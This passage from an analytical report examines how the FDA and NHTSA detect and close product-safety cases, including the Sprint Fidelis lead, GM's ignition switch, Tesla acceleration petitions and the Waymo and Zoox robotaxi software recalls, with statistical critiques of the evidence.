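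Some gynecologists thought the FDA had been too restrictive. In Contemporary OB/GYN's *Open letter to the FDA regarding its ruling on power morcellation*, Sarah Kilpatrick, a physician on the journal's board, argued that hundreds of women would have major open surgery, which she considered a greater risk than a hidden sarcoma. Open surgery does carry a higher risk of infection and a longer recovery. Whether it is the worse choice depends on the patient's risk of sarcoma, which rises with age.

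FDA (2017) reviewed newer studies and confirmed its earlier concern. The agency's current advice, *Laparoscopic Power Morcellators*, puts the chance of a hidden sarcoma between 1 in 225 and 1 in 580. It recommends morcellators only for selected women and only with a containment system, and it warns against using them for fibroid surgery in women over 50. This advice takes account of much of the gynecologists' argument but does not return to the old estimate.

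### The Sprint Fidelis heart lead

When the heart falls into a dangerous rhythm, an implanted defibrillator shocks it through a wire called a lead. In 2004 the manufacturer Medtronic began selling an unusually thin lead, the Sprint Fidelis. If the lead broke, the device could deliver repeated unnecessary shocks or fail to deliver a needed one.

Robert Hauser, a cardiologist at the Minneapolis Heart Institute, noticed the problem at his own clinic. In *Early failure of a small-diameter high-voltage implantable cardioverter-defibrillator lead* (2007), Hauser and colleagues reported six failures among 583 Fidelis leads, 4 to 23 months after surgery. Five of the six patients had received multiple unnecessary shocks. The Fidelis leads had held up significantly less well than the clinic's 285 older Medtronic Quattro leads (P = .005).

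The clinic stopped using the Fidelis lead in January 2007, and Hauser contacted Medtronic in early February, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group. By then the FDA's database contained 599 reports of injuries associated with the lead. The agency began to monitor the lead closely that month, after Hauser called (*Medtronic in hot seat over Fidelis recall*, The Silver Sheet).

Medtronic wrote to doctors in March but kept selling the lead. The British regulator's *Medical device alert* (MHRA, 2007) summarises the findings as suggesting that surgeons might be causing the fractures by bending or kinking the lead as they implanted it. Lamb's *Is This What Medtronic’s March 21, 2007 “Dear Doctor” Letter Said About* reposts an unconfirmed copy of the letter, which gives a two-year survival rate of 98.9 percent for the lead and describes it as in line with other Medtronic leads.

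In MPR News' *Did Medtronic act quickly enough on recall?* (2007), a Medtronic spokesman said that some centers had implanted hundreds of the leads without trouble, whereas a design fault should show up everywhere. Hauser's rule, by contrast, was that three failures of the same kind at one center deserve attention because they are unlikely to be due to chance.

Both arguments can be checked against Medtronic's own later figures. In October 2007 it estimated that 2.3 percent of Fidelis leads and 0.9 percent of Quattro leads had failed by 30 months. If the failure rate and the pace of surgery were both steady, the clinic's leads had been in place for about 14 and a half months on average. The clinic saw six failures, when it should have seen about 6.5 at the Fidelis rate or 2.5 at the Quattro rate. A clinic that size would see six or more failures about 4 percent of the time with a lead as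 good as the Quattro.

The cluster of six failures is suggestive, but a company that hears from dozens of large clinics should expect a few such clusters by chance. The argument that other centers had no trouble is weaker. A center with 200 Fidelis leads of the same average age would have had about an 11 percent chance of seeing no failures at the higher rate, so some centers would be expected to report none even if the lead was defective. Five of the six failures in the cluster also had a common mechanism, broken conductors.

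On October 15, 2007, Medtronic stopped selling the lead. Its letter to doctors, *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007), reports 268,000 implants worldwide, 665 confirmed fractures in returned leads and five deaths to which a fracture may have contributed. The FDA classified the withdrawal as a Class I recall.

Medtronic said the difference in survival between its Fidelis and Quattro leads was not statistically significant, though it expected the difference to become so. One of its two estimates for the Fidelis, from a small study, supports that description. The other, from remote monitoring of about 25,000 leads, put survival between 96.9 and 98.3 percent, compared with 98.3 to 99.5 percent for the Quattro. If these are 95 percent intervals, ranges that barely touch normally indicate a significant difference. The estimates came from different kinds of monitoring, which weakens the comparison,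 but Medtronic had stronger evidence of a difference than its wording suggested. The difference of 1.4 percentage points also implied about 3,750 extra failures if all 268,000 Fidelis leads stayed in place for 30 months.

A count based on reports can miss many failures. Judging by the leads returned to Medtronic, only 0.8 percent had failed by 30 months, about a third of the rate among the patients the company followed. Most failed leads evidently never came back, and Medtronic acknowledged that the returns overstated the lead's reliability.

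MPR News reported that Hauser accepted the company's need for more data but thought the FDA should have asked it to pause sales in March. Daniel Schultz, who ran the agency's device center, replied that such decisions involve a "gray zone" with no clear line. Hauser's suggestion looks right. If implants continued at the average pace since 2004, doctors implanted roughly 50,000 more leads between the March letter and the October recall. Most patients could have received the Quattro instead, so a pause would have done them little harm.

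A late decision is also harder to correct when the device is implanted. Medtronic advised against removing working leads because published studies had found major complications in 1.4 to 7.3 percent of removals. By March 2009, its panel of doctors had linked 13 deaths to possible or likely fractures, and four of those deaths were associated with removal.

The risk of failure also kept rising after the first year, according to a 2009 study quoted on the cardiologist's blog Dr. Wes. After three years, 87.9 percent of Fidelis leads had survived, against 98.5 percent of comparison leads. Medtronic put the three-year failure rate at about 5 percent and argued that the hospital studies were too small to be reliable, whereas it had data on more than 20,000 patients (MPR News' *Medtronic defends device against critical studies* (2010)). A large sample reduces the effect of chance but does not correct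 for failures that the company never hears about.

### Reports the public could not see

After the recall, Medtronic reported about 50,000 Fidelis incidents through a channel that kept them out of MAUDE, according to Twin Cities Business' *Medtronic Denies Hiding Reports About Defibrillator Incidents*. An FDA spokeswoman said a company could receive this kind of exemption if it had taken reasonable steps to reduce the problem and further reports would not add "any significant new data".

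The channel, called alternative summary reporting, began in 1997. Manufacturers with an exemption sent the FDA a quarterly summary of well-known problems instead of a report on each one. Deaths generally still required individual reports. The agency granted 108 exemptions in all, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *CDRH Provides Statement on Efforts to Increase Transparency in Medical Device Reporting*.

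Kaiser Health News' *Hidden Harm* brought the program to wide attention in 2019. It found that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents through the program since 2016, involving about 100 devices. For surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, MAUDE listed fewer than 100 injuries in 2016, while the FDA accepted nearly 10,000 summary reports of stapler incidents that year (Kaiser Health News). The two figures are not directly comparable, because some of the summary reports described malfunctions that hurt nobody. But a surgeon who searched MAUDE for stapler problems would have seen only a small fraction of the reported incidents.

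The FDA's reason makes sense for its own staff, who could read the summaries and had little to learn from another description of a known fault, but it does not justify hiding the totals. Doctors choosing between two staplers need to know how often each one fails, and researchers cannot calculate a reporting ratio if one product's most common failure is missing from the data.

From 2017 the agency required companies to file a public companion report giving each quarter's total number of events. It then revoked the last exemptions, held by 13 manufacturers, and released the old data in June 2019 (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*). The FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting Data Files* now include more than 6 million events from 1999 to April 2019. A successor program lets companies summarize some malfunctions, but the summaries appear in the public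 database.

### Fewer people to check recalls

The FDA terminates a recall when it decides that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the device. It aims to do this within three months of the manufacturer finishing the work, but GAO found that the agency missed this target in 74 percent of the recalls it had terminated. Class I recalls took 263 business days on average.

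Officials told the auditors that they often skip reviews of manufacturers' progress reports and visits to check that hospitals have acted, because they move staff to new and high-risk recalls. The recall office had begun hiring three people and had contracted for a fourth, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the hiring, and the contract also ended.

The FDA also cannot make a manufacturer change its plan for a voluntary recall, for example to have it write to patients as well as doctors. GAO recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, plan staffing for recalls and consider whether the agency needs this power. The department agreed to the first recommendation and said it would consider the second.

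### Devices that use AI

Recall statistics give little information about medical devices that use AI. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the claims company Sedgwick counted 219 US device recalls in the first quarter of 2026, 24 of them mainly due to software. That category includes ordinary software, so AI could account for none of the 24 or most of them. GAO sorted its 3,934 recalls by class and medical specialty, which does not isolate AI either.

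The reporting rules also fit some AI errors badly. The FDA defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Suppose an AI tool for reading mammograms meets its specification by detecting 90 percent of cancers. When it misses one, it is still performing to specification, and the radiologist who relied on it may regard the miss as an ordinary error of judgement. The cancer may not be found until years later.

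Suppose a hospital buys new scanners and the tool's detection rate falls from 90 to 80 percent. Among 10,000 women, of whom 50 have cancer, the hospital should expect ten misses instead of five. Even if the hospital eventually identified every missed cancer, a standard significance test would detect the change only 56 percent of the time. A manufacturer that combined results from 20 such hospitals would almost certainly detect it, but only if the hospitals recorded which software version they used and sent back the final diagnoses.

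## Deciding on a cause and accepting a fix

Vehicle investigators often have to settle on a cause. NHTSA closes many cases without showing that the incident rate is low, either because it blames the drivers or because it accepts that the manufacturer has fixed the fault. The soundness of these closures depends on the evidence that the drivers were responsible or that the fix works.

### Airbags that did not open

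In February 2014 GM began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was being driven, sometimes because the driver's knee had knocked the keys. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. The recalls grew to 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries by June 2015.

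In September 2007, seven years before the recall, an NHTSA screener who looked for problems worth investigating proposed a case on the 2005–2006 Chevrolet Cobalt and the 2003–2005 Saturn Ion. The proposal cited 29 crashes, 11 injuries and 4 deaths in which the front airbags seemed to have failed to deploy. A panel of managers and staff discussed the proposal in November, and the agency rejected it without recording why.

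Staff later told the auditors that the panel had believed the airbags did not open because the drivers were not wearing seatbelts and the cars had left the road. The staff conceded that this belief rested on a flawed understanding of how airbags work. An airbag investigator had also argued against opening a case, because owners of these cars complained about unopened airbags at about the same rate as owners of similar cars.

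### How the categories hid the switch

NHTSA already had reports about the switch, but reports of the same fault ended up in different places. Manufacturers sorted their reports into 24 codes, although a car may have more than 15,000 parts, and NHTSA's contractors coded complaints from owners.

| Date | Report | Code |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | Owner's knee hit the keys of a Saturn Ion and the engine shut off, three times | Unknown or other; headlight switch |
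| March 2005 | GM employee's knee hit the key holder of a Cobalt, which stalled on a highway | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007 | GM bulletin on keys turning by accident and cutting electrical power | Steering |
| May 2007 | GM employee's knee switched off a Pontiac Solstice several times while driving | Electrical |
| June 2007 | Police file linking a fatal Cobalt crash to the switch | None of the listed systems |

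The airbag staff were studying crashes in which the airbags had not deployed. They could have learned why from reports of stalling, but those reports were filed under other codes.

Comparing complaint rates could not make up for this. Every model draws some complaints about airbags that did not deploy in crashes too gentle to need them. If comparable cars produce 50 such complaints per 500,000 vehicles, and a faulty switch adds 10 in a model of that size, the model has 60. Chance alone would produce at least that many about 9 percent of the time, so the model would look ordinary. If investigators counted only crashes in which the car had lost power before the impact, they would expect almost none in a sound model, and 10 would stand out.

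The information for such a count was available in at least one case. After a 2005 Cobalt hit trees in a fatal crash, a Wisconsin state trooper concluded that the ignition switch had apparently been in the "accessory" position, which kept the airbags from opening. The trooper searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalt ignitions turning off on the road, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the key. The car's event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data around a crash, also showed the switch in the accessory position.

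GM sent the trooper's report to NHTSA in June 2007, and two employees reviewed the file. Neither noted the trooper's finding. One, the airbag investigator, noted the recorder reading but attributed the failure to the long delay between the car's first and last impacts. NHTSA's crash investigators had also listed the switch among several possible causes, in a report they say they sent to the defects office in April. The defects office said its staff did not review the report.

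In 2007, one crash with several possible causes did not prove a defect. But it gave investigators a second explanation to test against the first, and they could have asked GM for recorder data from the other crashes in the proposal. Seatbelt use and leaving the road would not have repeatedly moved the ignition switch to "accessory".

### Later chances

NHTSA's associate administrator for enforcement, who had missed the panel meeting, told colleagues that the reports of fatal crashes made this a case "we want to jump on". The panel had asked for monitoring instead, and that job went to the screener who had written the proposal. The screener left in 2008, and nobody took over the monitoring.

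In 2010 another screener suggested looking again but dropped the idea after the airbag investigator found that the complaint rate was falling. In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems, and the 2005–2010 Cobalt ranked second for injury incidents and fourth for fatal ones. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents in a file format that NHTSA's analysis software could not read. Staff reviewed only one of 13 possibly relevant reports before the recall, and did not notice until afterwards that they had missed the others.

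A known cause can also make up for a low count. NHTSA's lawyers told the auditors that, to force a recall, the agency must show that a fault is severe and either how often it happens or why it happens. But the head of the screening division expected all three before proposing an investigation. Screeners therefore had to find the cause before anyone with the power and training to look for it had started.

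### When the driver gets the blame

Drivers sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake. The result can look just like an electronic fault, and the driver may believe their foot was on the brake. NHTSA faced this problem with Toyota. In 2011 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the agency had followed its established procedures in that case, but this does not guarantee that it reached the right answer.

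Tesla owners have made similar allegations, and NHTSA has now denied three petitions about them.

| | First petition | Second petition | Third petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged cause | An unidentified defect | Controls that lead drivers to press the wrong pedal | An electronics flaw |
| Vehicles | 662,109 | 2,259,157 | About 2.2 million |
| Review opened | January 2020 | April 2023 | June 2023 |
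| Denied | January 2021 | March 2026 | December 2026 |

The first petition cited 232 complaints, including 203 crashes, according to Insurance Journal (2021). This is about 31 crashes per 100,000 cars, roughly eight times the rate in the Actually Smart Summon case, so NHTSA could not have called the incidents rare. It denied the petition because it concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. AP's *US safety agency rejects petition to recall Tesla vehicles* reports that the evidence pointed to pedal error in every case "with data available". The agency also found no pedal, motor control or brake fault that had contributed to the incidents.

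These findings are much stronger than the explanation NHTSA accepted for the Cobalt, because investigators checked the claim of driver error against what the cars had recorded. But they don't rule out other causes. If the agency had usable data for 100 of the 246 complaints it eventually reviewed, and all 100 showed a driver's mistake, then by the rule of three up to 3 percent of such incidents could still have another cause, or about seven of the 246. This estimate assumes that the incidents without data are like the others. An electrical fault that made a car surge might also stop it from saving its data, and then the incidents without data would be the most likely to involve the fault.

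A car's log records the signal from the pedal sensor, so a faulty sensor could register a press that never happened. Investigators can check for this using evidence that does not depend on that sensor, such as a second pedal sensor, the brake-light switch, the pressure in the brake lines or an inspection of the pedal. If the driver was braking hard, some of these should show it.

### A petition that the logs cannot answer

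In many electric cars, releasing the accelerator slows the car sharply, so drivers rarely need the brake pedal. In the second petition, the petitioner argued that this makes drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal in an emergency, and wanted Tesla to make them take their foot off the pedals from time to time and use the brake before fully stopping.

In *Defect Petition Interlock Request* (2026), NHTSA refused the petition for several reasons. Most makers of electric cars use similar controls. Investigators found only a "handful" of collisions that might be relevant, and in those the cars responded correctly to their drivers. The agency also knew of no evidence that the proposed change would have prevented such incidents.

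The data from the cars do not count against this petition, because if the controls confuse drivers, the log will show the car responding correctly to a confused driver's inputs. Other manufacturers' use of the same design does not prove it safe either, since a shared design can be dangerous in every car that has it. The D.C. Circuit held in *Wheels* that manufacturers must expect some misuse.

The low count is the agency's best reason, but it is hard to reconcile with its findings on the first petition. In 2021 NHTSA blamed pedal errors for incidents that included about 200 crashes, in a group of Teslas that overlaps with this one. It found no design factor behind those errors and may have read the second petition as covering a narrower kind of mistake, but it does not explain the difference between the counts in its closing resume. Comparing wrong-pedal crashes per mile in Teslas, other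 electric cars and gasoline cars would have tested the claim directly.

The third petition asked NHTSA to reconsider its 2021 decision. The agency reviewed the petitioner's material, owners' complaints and information from Tesla, and denied the petition on December 4, 2026. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) quotes the agency as finding "no basis to correlate the petitioner's hypothesis" with the reported incidents. *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the agency thought driver error was the likely cause. Rejecting one theory of an electronic fault does not rule out others, so the case for driver error still depends heavily on the recorded data and component checks from the first review.

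### Two robotaxi cases closed after software recalls

When a manufacturer offers a fix, investigators have to judge whether it works. In May 2024 NHTSA opened preliminary evaluations of two driverless-car companies, and it closed both evaluations after software recalls.

| | Waymo (PE24016) | Zoox (PE24015) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | May 13, 2024 | May 10, 2024 |
| Estimated vehicles at opening | 444 | 500 |
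| Reports at opening | 22, including 17 crashes | 2 crashes |
| Reports by closing | 367, including 109 crashes | 4 crashes |
| Injuries by closing | 1 | 3 |
| Vehicles recalled | 672 in June 2024, 1,212 in May 2025 | 258 in March 2025 |
| Closed | July 25, 2025 | March 31, 2025 |

NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) describes Waymo cars hitting gates, chains and parked vehicles, driving in opposing lanes near oncoming traffic, and entering construction zones. The investigation covered how well the system avoided objects and responded to traffic signals and signs. Within a month the agency had identified more incidents and sent a second information request (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE24016-2*, 2024).

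Waymo's first recall followed a crash in which an empty car hit a wooden utility pole in Arizona. The second concerned chains, gates and similar barriers. *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* gives the final counts and reports that NHTSA closed the case based on its data review and Waymo's improvements. *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), a Husch Blackwell note to clients, states that none of the incidents caused a reported injury. That is true of the 22 initial reports, but the final count includes one injury.

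Robotaxis from Zoox, which Amazon owns, braked hard for no good reason, and people behind ran into them. According to NHTSA (2025), this could happen when a motorcyclist approached fast from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. All four collisions involved a vulnerable road user. One was not reportable under the Standing General Order, so the agency's crash reports alone would have missed it.

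Both companies updated their cars months before filing the recalls. Zoox had finished by November 7, 2024, and filed in March 2025. Waymo had updated every affected car by December 26, 2024, and filed its barrier recall in May 2025, according to NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025). When NHTSA closed the cases, Zoox's cars had run on the new software for almost five months and Waymo's for seven. The agency could therefore look at how the fixes had performed on the road, which it cannot do when it closes a case on the day a manufacturer promises a repair.

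### Showing that a software update worked

Four collisions are too few to show whether Zoox's update worked. Even if all four happened before the update, the fleet would have to drive about 1.1 times its earlier distance without a collision to show, at the 5 percent level, that the rate had fallen at all. Showing a fall of at least 90 percent would take about 11 times its earlier distance without a collision. Both figures assume that if the update had changed nothing, the collisions would be spread at random over all the miles.

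NHTSA used Zoox's records of hard braking, which the company identified by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration. This is a better measure than rear-end collisions because a car brakes hard far more often than it is hit from behind, so a change shows up much sooner. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) cites data from Zoox "demonstrating a resolution of these hard braking incidents after the software update". NHTSA published no counts, mileage or thresholds. If the updated software brakes just below the thresholds, the events will disappear from the data, but the driver behind will hardly notice the difference.

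The miles driven before and after an update also have to be comparable. If a robotaxi company updates its software to stop its cars hitting gates, and in the same month expands into a city with few gated parking lots, gate collisions per mile could fall even if the update didn't fix the problem.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 10 million | 10 million |
| Gate collisions | 30 | 6 |
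| Times a car met a gate | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Collisions per million miles | 3 | 0.6 |
| Collisions per 10,000 gates met | 3 | 3 |

Collisions per mile have fallen by 80 percent, but a car that encounters a gate is just as likely to hit it as before. The company's logs should show how often its cars encounter gates, so a regulator can ask for that number.

A gradual software update gives investigators a fairer comparison of the old and new versions than a quick one. Waymo began releasing its barrier software on November 7, 2024, and took seven weeks to update the last car. During that time, cars with the old and new versions could have been driving in the same cities, in the same weather and traffic. Zoox updated its fleet within about two days, so it had no such overlap. Seven weeks would not produce many collisions, so investigators would have to compare something more common, such as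 late braking near barriers.

Tests can fill some of the gaps in road data. An engineer can replay the sensor recordings from each original crash through the new software and see whether the car would now stop in time. This works well for a chain across a driveway, because the chain does not react to the car. It works less well for Zoox's problem, because a motorcyclist would respond differently to a car that braked more gently, and the recording cannot show how. Track tests or simulations in which the rider reacts to the car would be more informative.

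Passing the original scenarios is also weak evidence that the fix works, because the engineers probably used them to design it. If the software passed 22 new tests of the same kind, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 13 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take about 300 passes, with gates of different shapes seen in varied light and from varied angles. In the Autopilot case, NHTSA's test with the camera obscured raised doubts about a recall fix that nearly every car had received.

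Investigators also need to check whether a fix creates new faults. Zoox's cars braked too readily, and software that brakes less readily might stop too late for a pedestrian. The company would have to show that the update reduced unnecessary braking without reducing necessary braking. An update can also include unrelated changes, and a later update can undo the fix, so the same tests are worth repeating on later versions.

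### Waymo since the fix

Waymo's cars have hit gates since the company finished its barrier update. Platform Aeronaut, a website that republishes companies' crash reports to NHTSA, has two examples. In April 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped behind another car at a closed gate arm. The arm rose to let the other car through, and the Waymo car then hit the arm at 5 miles per hour (Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*). In July 2025, a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped at a closed barrier arm, then moved forward and touched it at 2 miles per hour.

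The update did not prevent every collision with a gate, but the two crashes do not prove that it failed. The Los Angeles car had evidently detected the barrier, because it stopped for it, but it then wrongly moved again. That may be a different fault from the one Waymo fixed. Two crashes are also weak evidence of whether the crash rate fell sharply or stayed the same in a fleet that was covering about two million miles a week by late 2025. The totals of 367 reports and 109 crashes do not help, because they combine the periods before and after the updates.

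In 2025 a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus, passing its extended stop arm and the students getting off. Although a large number of safe miles often counts in a manufacturer's favor, NHTSA (2025) concluded from Waymo's mileage that the software had probably encountered other school buses and made the same mistake before.

A fix for gates and chains gives no reason to expect better behavior around school buses, so the car passing the bus does not make NHTSA's judgement about barriers wrong. But the 2024 investigation also covered whether the cars obeyed traffic controls, which include a school bus's stop arm. The car that passed the bus ran the same fifth-generation system that NHTSA had investigated, as did the car that struck a child in Santa Monica in 2026. The July 2025 closure now looks too early to have settled whether that system reliably obeys traffic controls.

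The recall query on Waymo's school bus update suggests that the company's fixes can fall short, which is a reason for caution about the barrier fix too. NHTSA could settle much of the doubt about gates by publishing Waymo's rate of collisions per gate encountered before and after December 2024.

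## Audits of closed cases and monitoring after closure

The July 2025 closure of the Waymo case now looks doubtful only because one of the cars later passed a stopped school bus and people noticed. Most closures are never tested by an incident like that, and NHTSA does not appear to publish regular reviews of its closed cases. The closest substitutes are audits by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), which examine how NHTSA makes decisions, and a data set that two researchers built from the agency's opening and closing resumes.

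### The 2015 audit

DOT OIG's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) followed GM's ignition switch recalls. The auditors interviewed the staff who screened complaints, sat in on meetings about possible cases, and reviewed the investigations that screeners proposed in 2013.

NHTSA had no detailed guidance on how to weigh the rate of complaints, the severity of a problem and its cause, and its managers disagreed. The head of screening wanted all three. The director of the defects office thought a cause was unnecessary and wanted screeners to concentrate on the danger, while two investigative chiefs cared more about a pattern of safety concerns than about its cause. One screener relied on a "gut feeling" about the office's interest in an issue.

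In 2013, screeners proposed 56 investigations of cars and other light vehicles. NHTSA did not pursue 32 of them, and it had no documented justification for 18 of those decisions. When the review panel gave a reason, such as "minimal hazard", it did not record the evidence. In a 2014 case, the director dismissed a proposal to investigate sudden loss of power steering as a minimal hazard, although the problem had drawn more than 1,000 complaints by November of that year. The manufacturer had extended its warranty to cover the fault, but NHTSA had not checked whether the extension dealt with the problem.

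NHTSA listed declined proposals as "monitored" but did not track who was monitoring them. Four of the eight screeners treated the label as a denial. Screeners also said a rejected proposal needed ever more incidents before anyone would reconsider it. The earlier complaints are still evidence, so a second proposal should need fewer new ones.

The quickest decisions came before anyone proposed an investigation. One employee spent roughly half of each working day reading about 330 complaints, or about 44 seconds on each, and screened out about 90 percent of them. More experienced screeners read the rest. They recorded no justification for about 57 percent of the complaints they rejected in the last quarter of 2013.

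### The 2023 audit

DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) covers 27 investigations drawn at random from the 69 that NHTSA opened in 2018 and 2019, and eight selected from the 31 it opened in 2021, after it had introduced new procedures. NHTSA missed its time targets in 26 of the 27 earlier investigations and seven of the eight later ones.

| Type of investigation | Target, in days | Average days open, 2018–2019 cases | Average days open, 2021 cases |
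|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 | 617 | 296 |
| Engineering analysis | 365 | 1,001 | 307 (one case) |
| Defect petition | 120, by regulation | 339 | 175 (one case) |
| Recall query | 120 | 488 | None sampled |

The shorter average for the 2021 cases is weak evidence of improvement. Four of the eight were still open when the auditors measured them, and they had had less time to run long than the earlier cases. Eleven of the 27 earlier cases were also still open, so the final averages for both groups must be higher.

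The records were also incomplete. Documents were missing from 22 of the 24 files that the auditors could check in the older group, and investigators had not followed written procedures in any of the eight newer cases. The missing documents included analyses of how much harm a defect might cause. The database held no risk matrix score for 13 of 30 investigations. Without the score, a later reader cannot tell whether investigators thought a fault was rare, mild or both.

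The auditors also followed ten high-priority issues that had not yet become investigations. More than eight months later, NHTSA was still reviewing five of them, including three it had rated red. The issues were 771 days old on average. NHTSA had neither opened a case on these five nor dismissed them, so the public had no decision to question.

Investigators did not have to record their discussions with manufacturers. In one case NHTSA decided not to investigate because it expected the manufacturer to act soon. Four months later the manufacturer could not recall the discussion and had done nothing.

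Neither audit tested whether NHTSA was right to close its cases, but the 2023 audit lists the agency's reasons for closing some of them. NHTSA closed a case on power failures in Freightliner trucks because it had only one report since 2010 and no crashes or injuries. It closed one on slack seatbelts in Jeeps and Dodges because occupants could notice the fault, failures were becoming less frequent and nobody had been hurt. Both sets of reasons sound sensible, though a screener had also dropped the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010 because its complaint rate was falling.

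### NHTSA's replies and the recommendations

In 2015 NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations and promised to carry them out by June 2016. The recommendations included written guidance on how much evidence an investigation needs, documented reasons for each decision, and a named person to watch each monitored issue. According to a later letter from DOT OIG, some were still open after September 2016, including one on the quality of manufacturers' early warning data that had been due in May 2016.

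In 2023 NHTSA accepted 10 of 12 recommendations in full and one in part. It rejected the recommendation to adopt a consistent procedure for negotiating with manufacturers, arguing that this would reduce its flexibility, but agreed to record the outcomes of negotiations. It also objected that missing documents and missed targets did not show that its safety work was inadequate. It explained that it deliberately keeps some cases open so that staff can oversee a recall.

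That objection is fair, since a late and badly documented investigation can still reach the right answer. But an outsider would need the missing documents to check that answer.

NHTSA said it had completed seven of the 12 recommendations and asked the auditors to close them. The DOT OIG (2023) summary lists all 12 as "resolved but open", which means the agency had proposed acceptable action but the auditors had not yet confirmed it. The summary gives no later status.

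Outsiders can check one of NHTSA's commitments, which was to set up a system by July 2023 for answering defect petitions within the 120 days that its regulations allow. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026) dates the petition on Tesla's pedals to March 2023, so NHTSA took three years to deny it, about nine times the limit. The petition alleging an electronics flaw took even longer.

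Auditors can also close a recommendation too soon. In 2011 DOT OIG asked NHTSA to record its review of every complaint. DOT OIG closed that recommendation in June 2012, after NHTSA showed that its database tracked who had reviewed each complaint and when (DOT OIG). Judging by the 57 percent figure from late 2013, the database did not make screeners explain their decisions. DOT OIG (2016) later assessed how NHTSA had carried out the 2011 recommendations.

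NHTSA has received little outside scrutiny lately. FreightWaves' *OIG report flags ongoing safety challenges for DOT in highway safety* describes a July 2025 audit of NHTSA's special crash investigations program, whose staff had linked a Cobalt crash to the ignition switch. The audit's three recommendations were still open. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) counts 22 audit reports from October 2025 to March 2026, none of them on NHTSA.

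### The error rate is unknown

Damavandi and Astvansh's *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* compiles the resumes of 628 investigations that NHTSA opened and 577 that it closed between January 2009 and May 2021. They and their assistants copied the text by hand from the agency's files and linked it to complaints and recalls. The cases involved 187 manufacturers.

Of the 577 closed investigations, 268 (46 percent) led to no recall. That percentage does not show how often NHTSA judged a suspected defect harmless, because the total includes petitions and administrative queries and may include preliminary evaluations that the agency closed only because it had upgraded them.

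Closed investigations lasted 320 days on average, with a median of 212. Preliminary evaluations averaged 203 days, about a third of the figure in the 2023 audit. The two figures cover different years, and a data set of closed cases excludes slow ones that are still open.

Damavandi and Astvansh did not test what predicts the outcome of an investigation. In their data, engineering analyses began with an average of 105 complaints to NHTSA, compared with 33 for preliminary evaluations, so a higher complaint count may be a reason for continuing an investigation. But most engineering analyses follow a preliminary evaluation, which gives complaints more time to accumulate, so the higher count may also be a result of the investigation.

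Nobody seems to have published how often a recall for the same fault follows an investigation closed without one, so the error rate of closure is unknown. The data set gives some indication, because 290 of its 309 investigations linked to a recall closed after the recall. The other 19 or so closed on the same day or earlier, in one case nearly five years earlier.

Those 19 cases, about 3 percent of all closures, cannot be used as an error rate. Some manufacturers may have promised a recall before the closure and filed it afterwards. The data set also relies on NHTSA to link recalls to investigations, and the agency may not do so when a fault resurfaces years after a case has closed.

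Researchers could estimate the error rate more closely by matching the 268 cases to later recalls of the same parts in the same models, but this would still miss dangerous products that nobody looked at again. A regulator could instead choose closed cases at random and ask the manufacturers for every complaint and warranty claim received since closure. If 60 such reviews found no mistakes, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the error rate at 5 percent.

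The known mistakes, such as the GM carburetors and the first Autopilot case, also cannot be used to estimate how often regulators close cases wrongly, because people remember those cases for having gone wrong.

### How a closed case reopens

Anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate a defect, including one it has investigated before. If the agency refuses, it must publish its reasons, but petitioners have little chance of overturning the refusal in court after the ruling in *Dole*. They may also wait a long time for an answer. The 2023 auditors found one petitioner who waited 331 days for NHTSA to grant a petition and another who waited 695 days for a denial.

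NHTSA can also reopen a matter itself, and a recall makes this easier. After Ford recalled pickups whose power tailgates could open on the road, the agency closed its preliminary evaluation and later began a recall query to check the repair and whether the recall covered enough trucks. Another query concerned failures after the repair in a 2019 recall. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists 63 complaints for that query, which lasted 165 days. In the school bus case, NHTSA opened its query on November 6, 2026, eleven months after Waymo filed the recall.

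DOT OIG (2018) found that NHTSA lacked an adequate process for monitoring recalls of light passenger vehicles. Still, a recall produces completion figures and a repair to test. When NHTSA closes a case as low risk, there is no repair to check, and the case stays closed unless new complaints, a petition or a serious crash draws attention to it.

In aviation, the NTSB never officially closes an investigation and can accept new evidence at any time (49 CFR 845.33). Parties to an investigation and others with a direct interest can petition the board to change its findings if they have new evidence or can show an error. In 1989 a United Airlines Boeing 747 lost a cargo door near Hawaii, and nine passengers died. The NTSB first concluded that the door had been improperly latched. After a search team recovered the door from the ocean floor, the board issued a new report in 1992 that attributed the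 accident to a faulty switch or wiring.

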